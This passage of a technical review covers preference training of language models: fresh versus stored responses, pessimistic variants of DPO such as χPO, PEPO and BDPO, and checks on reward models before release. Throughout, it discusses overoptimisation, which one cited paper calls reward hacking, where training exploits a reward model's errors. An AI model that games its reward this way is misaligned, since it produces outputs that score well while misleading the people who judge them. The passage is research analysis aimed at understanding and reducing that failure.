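This is unusually strong evidence for extrapolation. The training responses came from the models themselves, not from another model. Refusal was the only goal, so the drop in refusals was not a trade-off with helpfulness. When both responses in a pair were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one, but choosing at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals, which contained no harmful answers, also lowered the refusal rate.

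It also suggests another explanation for the improvement in Xu and colleagues' safety test. Each pair they removed had two safe or two unsafe responses, much like the pairs that caused displacement here. Removing them may have helped because the responses were similar, not only because the labels were noisy.

Displacement is sometimes harmless. The reference model has often learned to imitate the preferred responses, so they resemble its typical output. In that case, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the preferred responses is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive, so even a change that improves the model tends to lower their average log-probability. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation tests, win rates at first rose as this average fell. Razin and colleagues also think that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following,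 where a similar answer can replace the preferred one.

### Fresh responses without new human labels

It is not obvious why fresh responses should help if the reward model that labels them was trained on the same stored pairs that DPO would use.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this on four datasets, including summaries and chatbot conversations. A gold model with 11 billion parameters labelled all the pairs, so there were no human labelling errors. The offline learner trained directly on the stored pairs. The online learner wrote new responses during training, and a proxy model fitted to the same stored pairs chose between them. Both used the IPO loss. At the same KL divergence, the online learner generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried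 many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner, so poor tuning of the offline method doesn't explain the gap.

They then saved every response and label from the online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them. On three of the datasets, this model did little better than the one trained on the original stored pairs, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm. The experiment follows the design of Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari tests, in which a passive agent failed on data that another agent had collected. Broad coverage over the whole run was not enough to match the online learner, which had also received responses close to what it was writing at the time.

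An offline learner also barely improved on its starting point when both responses in each pair came from the final, well-trained online model. It did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Stored pairs therefore need to resemble what the model being trained would write, even if those responses are worse than the online model's.

The result also depended on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one, and the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. This suggests that stale data do more harm when training also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' account of displacement.

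The fourth dataset, of chatbot conversations, was an exception. With the IPO loss, shuffled data came close to online performance, and with the imitation loss, ordinary stored pairs did about as well as fresh responses. Larger policies narrowed the gap on some tasks but did not reliably close it. The largest had 11 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show how large the gap would be for the leading models of 2026.

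In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested when fresh responses matter. They varied how old the training responses could become before the current model wrote new ones. Fresher responses led to faster improvement on a task where the best response was as short as possible, a length the reference model rarely produced, but made almost no difference on a task where the best response had a typical length. Fresher responses also led to higher gold scores in a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

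Extrapolation explains only part of this benefit. Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple problem where the learner knew the exact reward of every response and so could not misjudge it. Fresh responses helped there because training on old ones moved the policy too slowly towards rare, good responses.

### How often the responses need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how quickly the benefit disappears as responses age. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on chat, where a fixed reward model ranked the responses. They generated new responses with a copy of the model and varied how often they updated that copy. They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several new responses to each prompt. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4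 models.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
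| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Training without refreshing achieved roughly half the gain of refreshing at every update. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates recovered essentially all of the rest. Chat needed more frequent refreshing, as an interval of 10 updates gave 97% of the full gain on AlpacaEval but only 67% on Arena-Hard, while an interval of 5 gave over 90% on both. At an interval of 100, chat training was too unstable to use. Even with long intervals, the model learned from new responses throughout training, so these results do not show that a handful of fresh examples would be enough.

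DPO and GRPO performed about equally well when both used fresh responses. This suggests that DPO's loss does not inevitably lead to the collapse Xu and colleagues saw on programming problems. Displacement was also mild in mathematics. Preferred responses did not become much less likely during online and semi-online training, and adding a term to keep them likely did not help.

The mathematics result is the cleaner evidence on stale responses, because the same program checked old and new answers. But the learners with fresh responses also trained on more varied examples. The chat experiment used only 1,000 prompts, and one pass through them took 32 updates. Over 1,500 updates, a learner that never refreshed its responses would have trained on the same ones about 47 times. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from repetition.

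Sampling fresh responses during training does not correct a reward model's biases. In the chat experiments, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model favoured longer responses. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by choosing the version of each model with the best length-adjusted score, and AlpacaEval adjusts its scores in a similar way.

Online training also does not protect abilities that the reward does not measure. Training on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised accuracy to 57.3%, and the model still did well on the chat benchmarks.

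## Experiments: pessimistic and constrained training of language models

Fresh responses reduce the failures of offline preference training, but a developer may have only a fixed set of stored pairs. Several methods try to get more from those pairs by changing the loss, often by a single term. To make training more cautious, different methods penalize departures from the reference model more strongly, imitate the preferred responses, use disagreement between several models, or limit how much the model can gain by making rejected responses less likely.

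### A stronger penalty for rare responses

DPO measures how far training has moved a response by the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. *Chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO), the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, replaces $\ln z$ with $\phi(z)=z+\ln z$:

$$L_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}\left[\lambda\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\right)-\lambda\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]\right)\right]$$

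The clip keeps the difference between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. The extra $z$ has little effect on small changes but dominates large ones. When a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, $\ln z$ rises by 6.9 and $\phi(z)$ by about 1,006. A given difference in reward therefore justifies a much smaller change in probability than under DPO.

In the earlier example with four responses, the KL-penalised policy with λ = 0.05 gives the rare bad response 96% of the time after a wrong guess and earns an average reward of 0.02. With the same wrong scores and λ, the ideal χPO policy gives the bad response 0.5% of the time and the safe one 99.4% of the time, and earns an average reward of 0.497.

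χPO restricts the policy just as tightly when the guess is right. The rare good response gets only 0.5% of the probability, so the policy's expected reward is 0.502, compared with 0.98 for the KL-penalised policy. If right and wrong guesses are equally likely, both policies average 0.50, so χPO here removes the worst outcome without improving the average. It improves the average only if rare responses with high scores tend to be worse than the safe one, which is plausible because of the optimizer's curse.

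Huang and colleagues prove that with $n$ pairs, the loss compared with any policy $\pi^*$ is, with high probability, at most proportional to

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C^{\pi^*}$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the responses $\pi^*$ gives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, and $V$ is a bound on the differences between implicit rewards. In the example, $C$ is 2 for a policy that always gives the safe response and 2,000 for one that always gives the same rare response. This is a single-policy guarantee, which plain DPO lacks. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the model can represent the ideal χPO policy, and that the stored responses came from the reference model. The best λ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which the developer doesn't know. Choosing λ without knowing it gives a weaker bound,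 with $C$ in place of $\sqrt{C}$.

The assumption that the reference model generated the responses often fails. Barla and colleagues simulated a case with three responses, where the best one made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference model. χPO failed because its penalty depends on the reference model's probabilities, so it discounted the response with the most evidence. Even with exact rewards, the ideal χPO policy at their λ of 0.001 gives the best response only about 12% of the time.

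### Imitating the preferred responses

A simpler remedy adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this is also a form of pessimism. They start from the fact that many reward models may fit the same pairs about equally well, and choose among them by minimising

$$L(r)+\eta\,\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

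$L(r)$ is the usual loss of a reward model on the pairs. The second term is the largest improvement, as measured by $r$, that any policy could achieve over some baseline responses. High scores for responses unlike the baseline make this term large, so the method assigns them only if they clearly improve the fit to the pairs.

The earlier formula for the best policy turns this into a loss for the language model. For each prompt, the maximum is $\lambda\ln Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]$, and the reward is $r=\lambda\ln(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\ln Z(x)$. Substituting the second expression into the first cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\ln(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. With the preferred responses as the baseline, the loss becomes

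$$L_{\text{DPO}}-\eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

plus a constant. In the example with responses A, B and C, the policy favouring A and the policy favouring C had the same DPO loss. Their values of $-\ln\pi(A)$ are 0.36 and 3.0, so even a small supervised term makes the first policy better.

Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall against any well-covered policy shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The proof requires a *convex* set of reward functions, which contains the average of any two of its members. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not satisfy this condition. In their four-response example, the learner considers only two reward functions, each of which treats a different rare response as the good one. When neither response appears in the data, the two resulting policies are mirror images with the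 same supervised loss, so the extra term cannot help. If the learner could also consider the average of the two functions, the extra term would favour that average, and the policy would give the safe response 99.8% of the time.

The weight of the supervised term is also hard to choose. Cho and colleagues calculate that with λ = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the supervised term pushes up the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. DPO's push weakens as the model learns the pair, while the supervised push stays constant. In a deliberately extreme test, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 1% of a dataset. This combination drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference. Barla and colleagues used a weight of only 0.005.

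Results for the supervised term are mixed. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that adding it to DPO improved the scores of two series of Zephyr models, with about 7 billion parameters, on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model from one of the same series on the same dataset of about 7,000 pairs. After an adjustment for length, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Preview's 6.29% of the time when it was trained with DPO and 5.50% of the time when the supervised term was added. This difference doesn't support the reported improvement, though it could be chance, since each rate would have a standard error of about 0.8 points if it were a simple count over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

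This method sacrifices the most potential improvement when the best response isn't among the preferred ones. In Song and colleagues' simulation, training improved the policy by moving probability from labelled responses to a better one outside the data, and a supervised term directly opposes this shift.

### Requiring several models to agree

Another approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest score among them, as Coste and colleagues did in 2023. Barla and colleagues cite this and a later study as evidence that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation. But the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues says that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for overoptimisation.

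As with the ensembles described earlier, the reward models can share errors. If raters preferred longer answers throughout the data, every model can learn to favour length, and even the lowest score for a padded answer will be too high.

Barla and colleagues apply the idea to DPO without a separate reward model. Their method, PEPO, splits the pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains one model on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The final policy is

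$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\propto\min_{\ell}\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

apart from a correction factor for each model and prompt. Suppose one model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, and another gives them 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The minima are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which rescale to 82%, 9% and 9%. C was the first model's favourite, but it becomes rare because the second model does not support it.

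PEPO does not need to know how likely the original source was to write each response, so it suits mixed-source datasets like UltraFeedback. Its guarantee also depends on the coverage of a single policy. With $|X|$ prompts and $|A|$ possible responses, the loss is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*e^{R}\,|X|\,|A|^2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $C^*$ compares the competing policy with the real source of the data. The proof treats every response as a separate entry in a table, with no generalisation between similar responses. For one prompt and the earlier figure of $10^{470}$ possible responses, it would require about 7,600 models at δ = 0.05, and a number of pairs that nobody could collect. The experiments used two to four models.

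All the models in an experiment share one frozen network and differ only in small added sets of weights (adapters), which have about 1% as many parameters as the network. This saves memory, but it also means that the ensemble members start out generalising in the same way. Training them on separate data can make their errors from noisy labels independent, but not the errors that come from the shared network.

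Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, then used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of its starting model. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

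PEPO's lead is larger than the reported standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points, but each result comes from one training run. The dataset also violates the assumption behind the other two methods' guarantees, and Barla and colleagues expect the gap to narrow when the reference model writes the responses. The table reports each method's best result from any pass through the data, so it doesn't show how well each method avoids a decline with further training. The training curves are better evidence of this. Plain DPO's win rate rose and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off with a large enough ensemble.

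Larger ensembles can do worse, because each model is trained on fewer pairs. On Mistral and Zephyr, using more than two models lowered the win rate. Splitting the data is especially harmful for rare responses. If only three pairs contain a certain kind of excellent answer, and each pair goes at random to one of three models, there is a 78% chance that at least one model gets none of them. The minimum then comes from whichever model gives that answer the lowest probability, often one that was trained on no examples of it.

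### Limiting what the model gains from rejected responses

*Bounded DPO* (BDPO), from Cho and colleagues, keeps training from driving the loss towards zero just by making the rejected response rarer. It replaces the rejected response's probability under the new model with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)=m\,\pi(y^-\mid x)+(1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$$

and uses the loss

$$L_{\text{BDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

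With $m$ = 0.5, removing the rejected response only halves the mixture. To lower the loss further, training has to make the preferred response more likely.

With λ = 0.1, the two policies from the A, B and C example now have different losses, 0.63 for the policy favouring A and 0.76 for the policy favouring C. The reference model's loss is 0.69, so training that lowers the loss can no longer end at the policy favouring C.

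Cho and colleagues prove that the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-m$ of its original probability if the loss falls at every step. This holds because the ratio of $\pi(y^+)$ to $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-)$ cannot drop below its starting value, nor $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-)$ below $(1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)$. The proof covers only a single pair. Training on a large dataset lowers the average loss, which can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee does not extend to every preferred response.

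BDPO also doesn't measure uncertainty. For a single pair, its loss is lowest when the model always gives the preferred response, even if that response was only the better of two bad ones or the rater made a mistake. Every other response loses probability, including any excellent one outside the data. So BDPO prevents one kind of drift but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is good.

Cho and colleagues tested BDPO on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. DPO-Positive, one of the rival methods, adds a penalty when a preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

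| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scored highest in all three columns, but each score comes from a single run. On the larger model it beat DPO by 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points for a success rate of 70% on 541 prompts.

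### Combined and calibrated methods

Missing coverage is only one cause of bad preference training. Chen and colleagues' method, DPO-COV, also deals with wrong labels and a preference for long answers. If $h_i$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses in pair $i$, its loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\kappa\,\xi_i-\eta\lambda\ln\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)-\ln\sigma\big(h_i+\omega(|y_i^+|-|y_i^-|)+\xi_i\big)\Big],\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

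The middle term is the supervised term introduced earlier. The term with ω attributes part of each preference to length, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With the paper's settings of ω = 0.0005 and λ = 0.05, this term adds 0.1 when the preferred response is 200 tokens longer, so the model can reach the same preference loss with a probability ratio 7.4 times smaller. The variable $\xi_i$ lets training discount a suspicious label, with a penalty set by κ. With κ = 0.7, it takes effect when the model assigns the recorded choice a probability below 30%.

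The guarantee allows for some wrong labels and still matches the usual rate for pessimistic methods, with an error bound that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs, $N$, up to a logarithmic factor. It again requires good coverage and a convex set of reward functions that includes the true one. The rate holds only if the total label noise grows no faster than about $\ln N$, which is about 9 for 7,000 pairs. Real preference data probably contain much more noise than that.

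In the test against GPT-4 Preview, the full method won 7.61% of the time, compared with 6.29% for DPO. The length term alone reached 7.30% and the allowance for wrong labels alone reached 7.04%, while the supervised term alone did worse than DPO. Most of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to missing coverage. Chen and colleagues do not include a version with the length and label terms but no supervised term, so their comparison does not show whether pessimism contributed anything.

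Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, try to calibrate the caution instead of setting it by hand. They use *conformal prediction*, which converts a model's past errors into sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability. For pairs, the method works as follows:

1. Train a pilot model with DPO on part of the labelled data.
2. Use the remaining labels to find how improbable a rater's choice has to be, according to the pilot, before the method can rule it out.
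3. For each new pair without a label, list the choices that remain possible: A, B or both.
4. Turn the list into limits on how strongly raters might prefer A, and train the final model for the worst case within those limits.

Suppose the lists are meant to contain the rater's choice for 95% of pairs, and the limits are meant to be correct for 70%. If a pair's list contains only A, the method assumes that raters prefer A at least $1-0.05/0.30$, or five sixths, of the time. The loss for that pair is then lowest when the model's implied preference for A is exactly five sixths. If the list contains both choices, the loss is lowest when the implied preference is one half.

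This prevents overconfidence about a comparison but limits the policy only weakly. With λ = 0.1, an implied preference of five sixths still allows the ratio of A's probability to B's to become 9.8 million times as large as under the reference model. The loss also depends only on that ratio, so it is no better than DPO at distinguishing the policy that favours A from the one that favours C.

Liu, Xu and colleagues bound the loss by a sum of three errors, which come from the limits of the model, the width of the conformal sets and the number of unlabelled examples. The bound requires a correct preference model, bounded scores and adequate coverage. They also prove that in some problems, the caution causes some loss that remains however many unlabelled examples the developer adds, unless the calibration improves too.

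The main test used Qwen3-8B and prompts with six ranked responses. At the same target coverage, the new method's prediction sets were 2.78% smaller on average than DPO's, so its rankings were slightly more informative. Its accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, against 66.5% for DPO. Both results measure how well the model ranks responses it did not write, so they are poor evidence about overoptimisation, which concerns the responses the model writes itself.

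### Caution when choosing among samples

A developer can also be cautious after training, when choosing which sampled response to show. Best-of-$n$ sampling can make no response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. In the four-response example with the wrong scores, best-of-10 picks the rare bad response 0.5% of the time, and its average reward is 0.497. Best-of-1,000 picks the bad response 39% of the time, and best-of-10,000 picks it 99% of the time. A small $n$ therefore works much like χPO's penalty and has the same drawback, because best-of-10 would also find the rare good response only 0.5% of the time.

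The alternative is to draw many samples but judge each one by a cautious score, as PEPO does. It draws a response from one model in the ensemble and compares the lowest probability any model gives that response with the probability from the model that drew it. The first divided by the second, leaving out the same correction factors as before, is the chance that PEPO accepts the response. In the example with two models, it accepts 55% of draws. But small disagreements multiply over a long response, and the acceptance rate fell towards zero with more training. Evaluating one 8-billion-parameter model then took about 80 hours on a single processor. For their main tests, Barla and colleagues therefore used a faster version that takes the minimum separately for each token, which needed about 1.25 hours on the same type of processor.

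They also tried a milder rule that uses the ensemble's average probability minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Their theory requires a multiple of $\sqrt{L-1}$ for an ensemble of $L$ models, or about 1.7 for four, but 0.1 worked better in practice. With this rule, the sampler accepted about 80% of draws and had a higher win rate than both DPO and the per-token version.

### Model sizes, judges and baselines

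The scores from these studies are not comparable. Barla and colleagues report a 76% win rate against the starting model, judged by another language model, while Chen and colleagues report a 7.6% win rate against a much stronger opponent. Cho and colleagues use a program to check whether responses follow instructions. Style and length are less likely to inflate its scores, but it measures a narrower skill.

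Most of the baselines are other ways of training on the same stored pairs. This is the right comparison for a developer who can't collect more data, but a developer with a usable reward model can also generate new responses, which led to much higher chat scores in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests.

None of these tests shows a gain on a frontier model. Most used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest model was Yi-34B, on which Barla and colleagues report that PEPO still performed well. The supervised term has been used on a model ten times as large, Nemotron-4 340B, and Cho and colleagues trace the term partly to that model's technical report. But its use there does not show how much it helped.

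The benefit could also shrink as models grow. Rafailov and colleagues found less overoptimisation in their largest models than in their smallest, which would mean these methods have less to correct in larger models. BDPO's lead over DPO on IFEval was 1.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.6 points at 7 billion, but single runs at two sizes cannot establish a trend.

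## Checking a preference-trained model before release

A developer can sample new responses from a language model and have people judge them, so reliance on unsupported responses should be easier to catch than a sepsis policy's reliance on untried doses. But a check will catch it only if it examines what the trained model writes and if the judgements don't share the errors of the reward model used in training. Many of the usual checks fail to meet one or both of these conditions.

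### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The easiest check is to hold out some preference pairs from training and count how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Lambert and Calandra reported in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the best accuracy developers usually reach is 60–75%. They also warned that developers were assuming an unproven link between reward-model scores and the trained model's quality.

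Held-out pairs usually come from the same models as the training pairs, so they have the same gaps. If a kind of bad answer appears once in 100,000 responses, as in the earlier example, a test set of 2,000 pairs has only a 4% chance of containing one. If it did contain one, a reward model that wrongly preferred that answer would lose just 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

The size of the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses can also be misleading. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, used an existing reward model to compare several preference datasets, and HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap. But when the language model wrote its own responses to HelpSteer3's prompts during training, the reward model's scores for them were inconsistent.

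### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a language model with 8 billion parameters, on tests that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Reward models with higher benchmark scores generally chose better responses, with a correlation of 0.87.

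Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of PPO training, which Malik and colleagues ran with 17 reward models. A very low score gave some warning of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model at all. These reward models and the language model had started from different versions of the underlying model. Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO.

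Extrapolation would explain both drops, since a reward model is probably less reliable on text and prompts unlike those it learned from. Choosing the best of 16 responses is a less demanding test than PPO training, which can move the model much further. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at picking the best response, but with two of them, quality fell quickly during PPO training, as measured by a separate gold model.

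Other studies also find that accuracy predicts little. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained one language model with 17 different reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a benchmark called CARE explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. Their accuracy correlated only 0.37 with the performance of the models trained with them, compared with 0.95 for a stricter score that also checks the reasoning. But all the accuracies lay between about 73% and 76%, and differences that small are unlikely to predict much.

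Weak correlations can also have causes other than extrapolation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can improve a language model very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the language model usually writes. The same reward model may give more varied scores to another language model's responses and train it well, so a benchmark that doesn't account for the language model being trained can't identify the best reward model for it.

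In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmark designs that do predict overoptimisation. They used each of 14 reward models to pick the best of up to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. They measured the area between the curves of reward model score and true accuracy, relative to the area under the accuracy curve. The table shows how much of the variation in this measure each of four benchmark designs explained for two language models.

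| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, one GPT-4o answer in three styles | 21% | 7% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% | 60% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 94% | 84% |

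The weakest design is the one the original RewardBench uses for mathematics. People's solutions average 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model can score well just by preferring short answers. Responses from many models work better because they cover more of what the reward model will have to score in training. The best of the 16 designs that Kim and colleagues tried probably looks a little better than it is, since they compared only 14 reward models, but luck can't explain a range from 3% to 94%. Mathematics also has definite right answers, which make such a test easier to build.

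*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) likewise found only a weak relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance in a synthetic test. The paper's slides add that reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in overoptimisation, and that on a fixed budget, more responses per prompt help more than additional prompts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that a pessimistic summary of a reward model's test results predicts the trained model's performance better than an average does. This makes sense if training steers the model towards the reward model's worst errors.

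Most of these studies measure the trained model's quality with automatic tests or another reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 measures of reward-model quality with people's preferences between the trained models. An LMArena post about the same work, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, suggests that accuracy may suit reward models used in training, and rank correlation may suit those used to compare finished models.

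Even a well-designed reward model benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, while training keeps changing what the language model writes. The benchmark can help a developer reject a poor reward model, but it can't show that the trained language model is good.

### Why importance weighting breaks down on long text

A developer can try to avoid collecting new ratings by reweighting the ratings of an older model's responses, but long responses make this difficult. A developer with access to both models can compute the weights, because language models calculate a probability for every token.

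Let $w$ be the importance weight of a whole response, and suppose that $\ln w$ is normally distributed over the old model's responses, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average weight has to be 1, so the mean of $\ln w$ is $-\sigma^2/2$. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is then $\sigma^2/2$ and the average squared weight is $e^{\sigma^2}$, which gives

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=e^{-\sigma^2}=e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

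If the KL divergence between the two models is 0.01 nats per token (nats are the unit when using natural logarithms), the divergence over a 500-token response is 5 nats. The effective sample size is then $e^{-10}$ of the log's size, or about 1 response in 22,000. It would be 1 in 7 for 100-token responses and 1 in 485 million for 1,000-token responses.

In the 500-token case, the typical response has a weight of 0.007, and about one response in 1,300 carries half of the total weight. A log of a few hundred responses will usually contain none of those. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction term in the doubly robust estimate almost disappears, so the estimate is little more than the fitted model's prediction.

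Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested importance weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the logged responses, and GPT-5's scores served as the truth. They used the log to evaluate a larger Llama model, the original model with different instructions, and a model told to be unhelpful. The effective sample size was 0.4–0.7% of the log, or 20 to 35 responses. Even a second run of the original model, which should have reached 100%, reached only 26%. They suspect the probabilities calculated afterwards did not match those used to write the responses.

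They then smoothed the weights so that each weight depended only on a cheap judge's score for the response. This raised the effective sample size to 82–95% for the three changed models, but the estimates put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Smoothing had removed the extreme weights but had not supplied the missing responses. Only 19–49% of the logged responses looked typical of the changed models, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 70%. However, a model that changed its behaviour on only 5% of prompts could easily pass that check.

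A log also has to keep whatever influenced the responses, such as a user's saved memories. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that if a log merges situations that need different weights, the data may not determine the new policy's value, however many records there are.

Developers still use weights in training, where the stored responses come from a slightly older version of the same model. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard approach of weighting tokens separately instead of multiplying their ratios, and *PipelineRL* (2025) caps the weights. *VESPO* (2026) points out that another method, adjusting the weight for length, introduces a bias. In the 500-token example, taking the 500th root of each weight would bring all the weights close to 1 and the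 effective sample size close to 100%, but the estimate would then be roughly the old model's average rating. These methods are reasonable between versions a few updates apart, but they can't replace a test of the new model.

For evaluation, Xiang and colleagues compare responses by meaning instead of by probability. They convert each prompt and response into a vector and give more weight to rated responses that lie close to the new model's responses. The estimate is

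$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(g(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\big)$$

where $\tilde z_j$ are the new model's responses, $z_i$ the rated ones, $g$ the human rating and $\hat g$ the prediction of a few small language models. The weights sum to 1. On human ratings from Chatbot Arena, the method's estimate of GPT-4's win rate was off by 3–5 percentage points on average. The doubly robust estimate was off by 9–13 points and plain importance weighting by 41, although both had to use approximate weights because the models' probabilities were not available.

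This method still needs support, in the sense that some rated responses must be close in meaning to what the new model writes. If the new model writes something unlike any rated response, the method matches it to the nearest ones anyway, so it would not reveal the failure. For agents that act over many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the log and runs the new model inside it, but the simulator may itself extrapolate beyond the logged data.

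### Fresh responses and their judges

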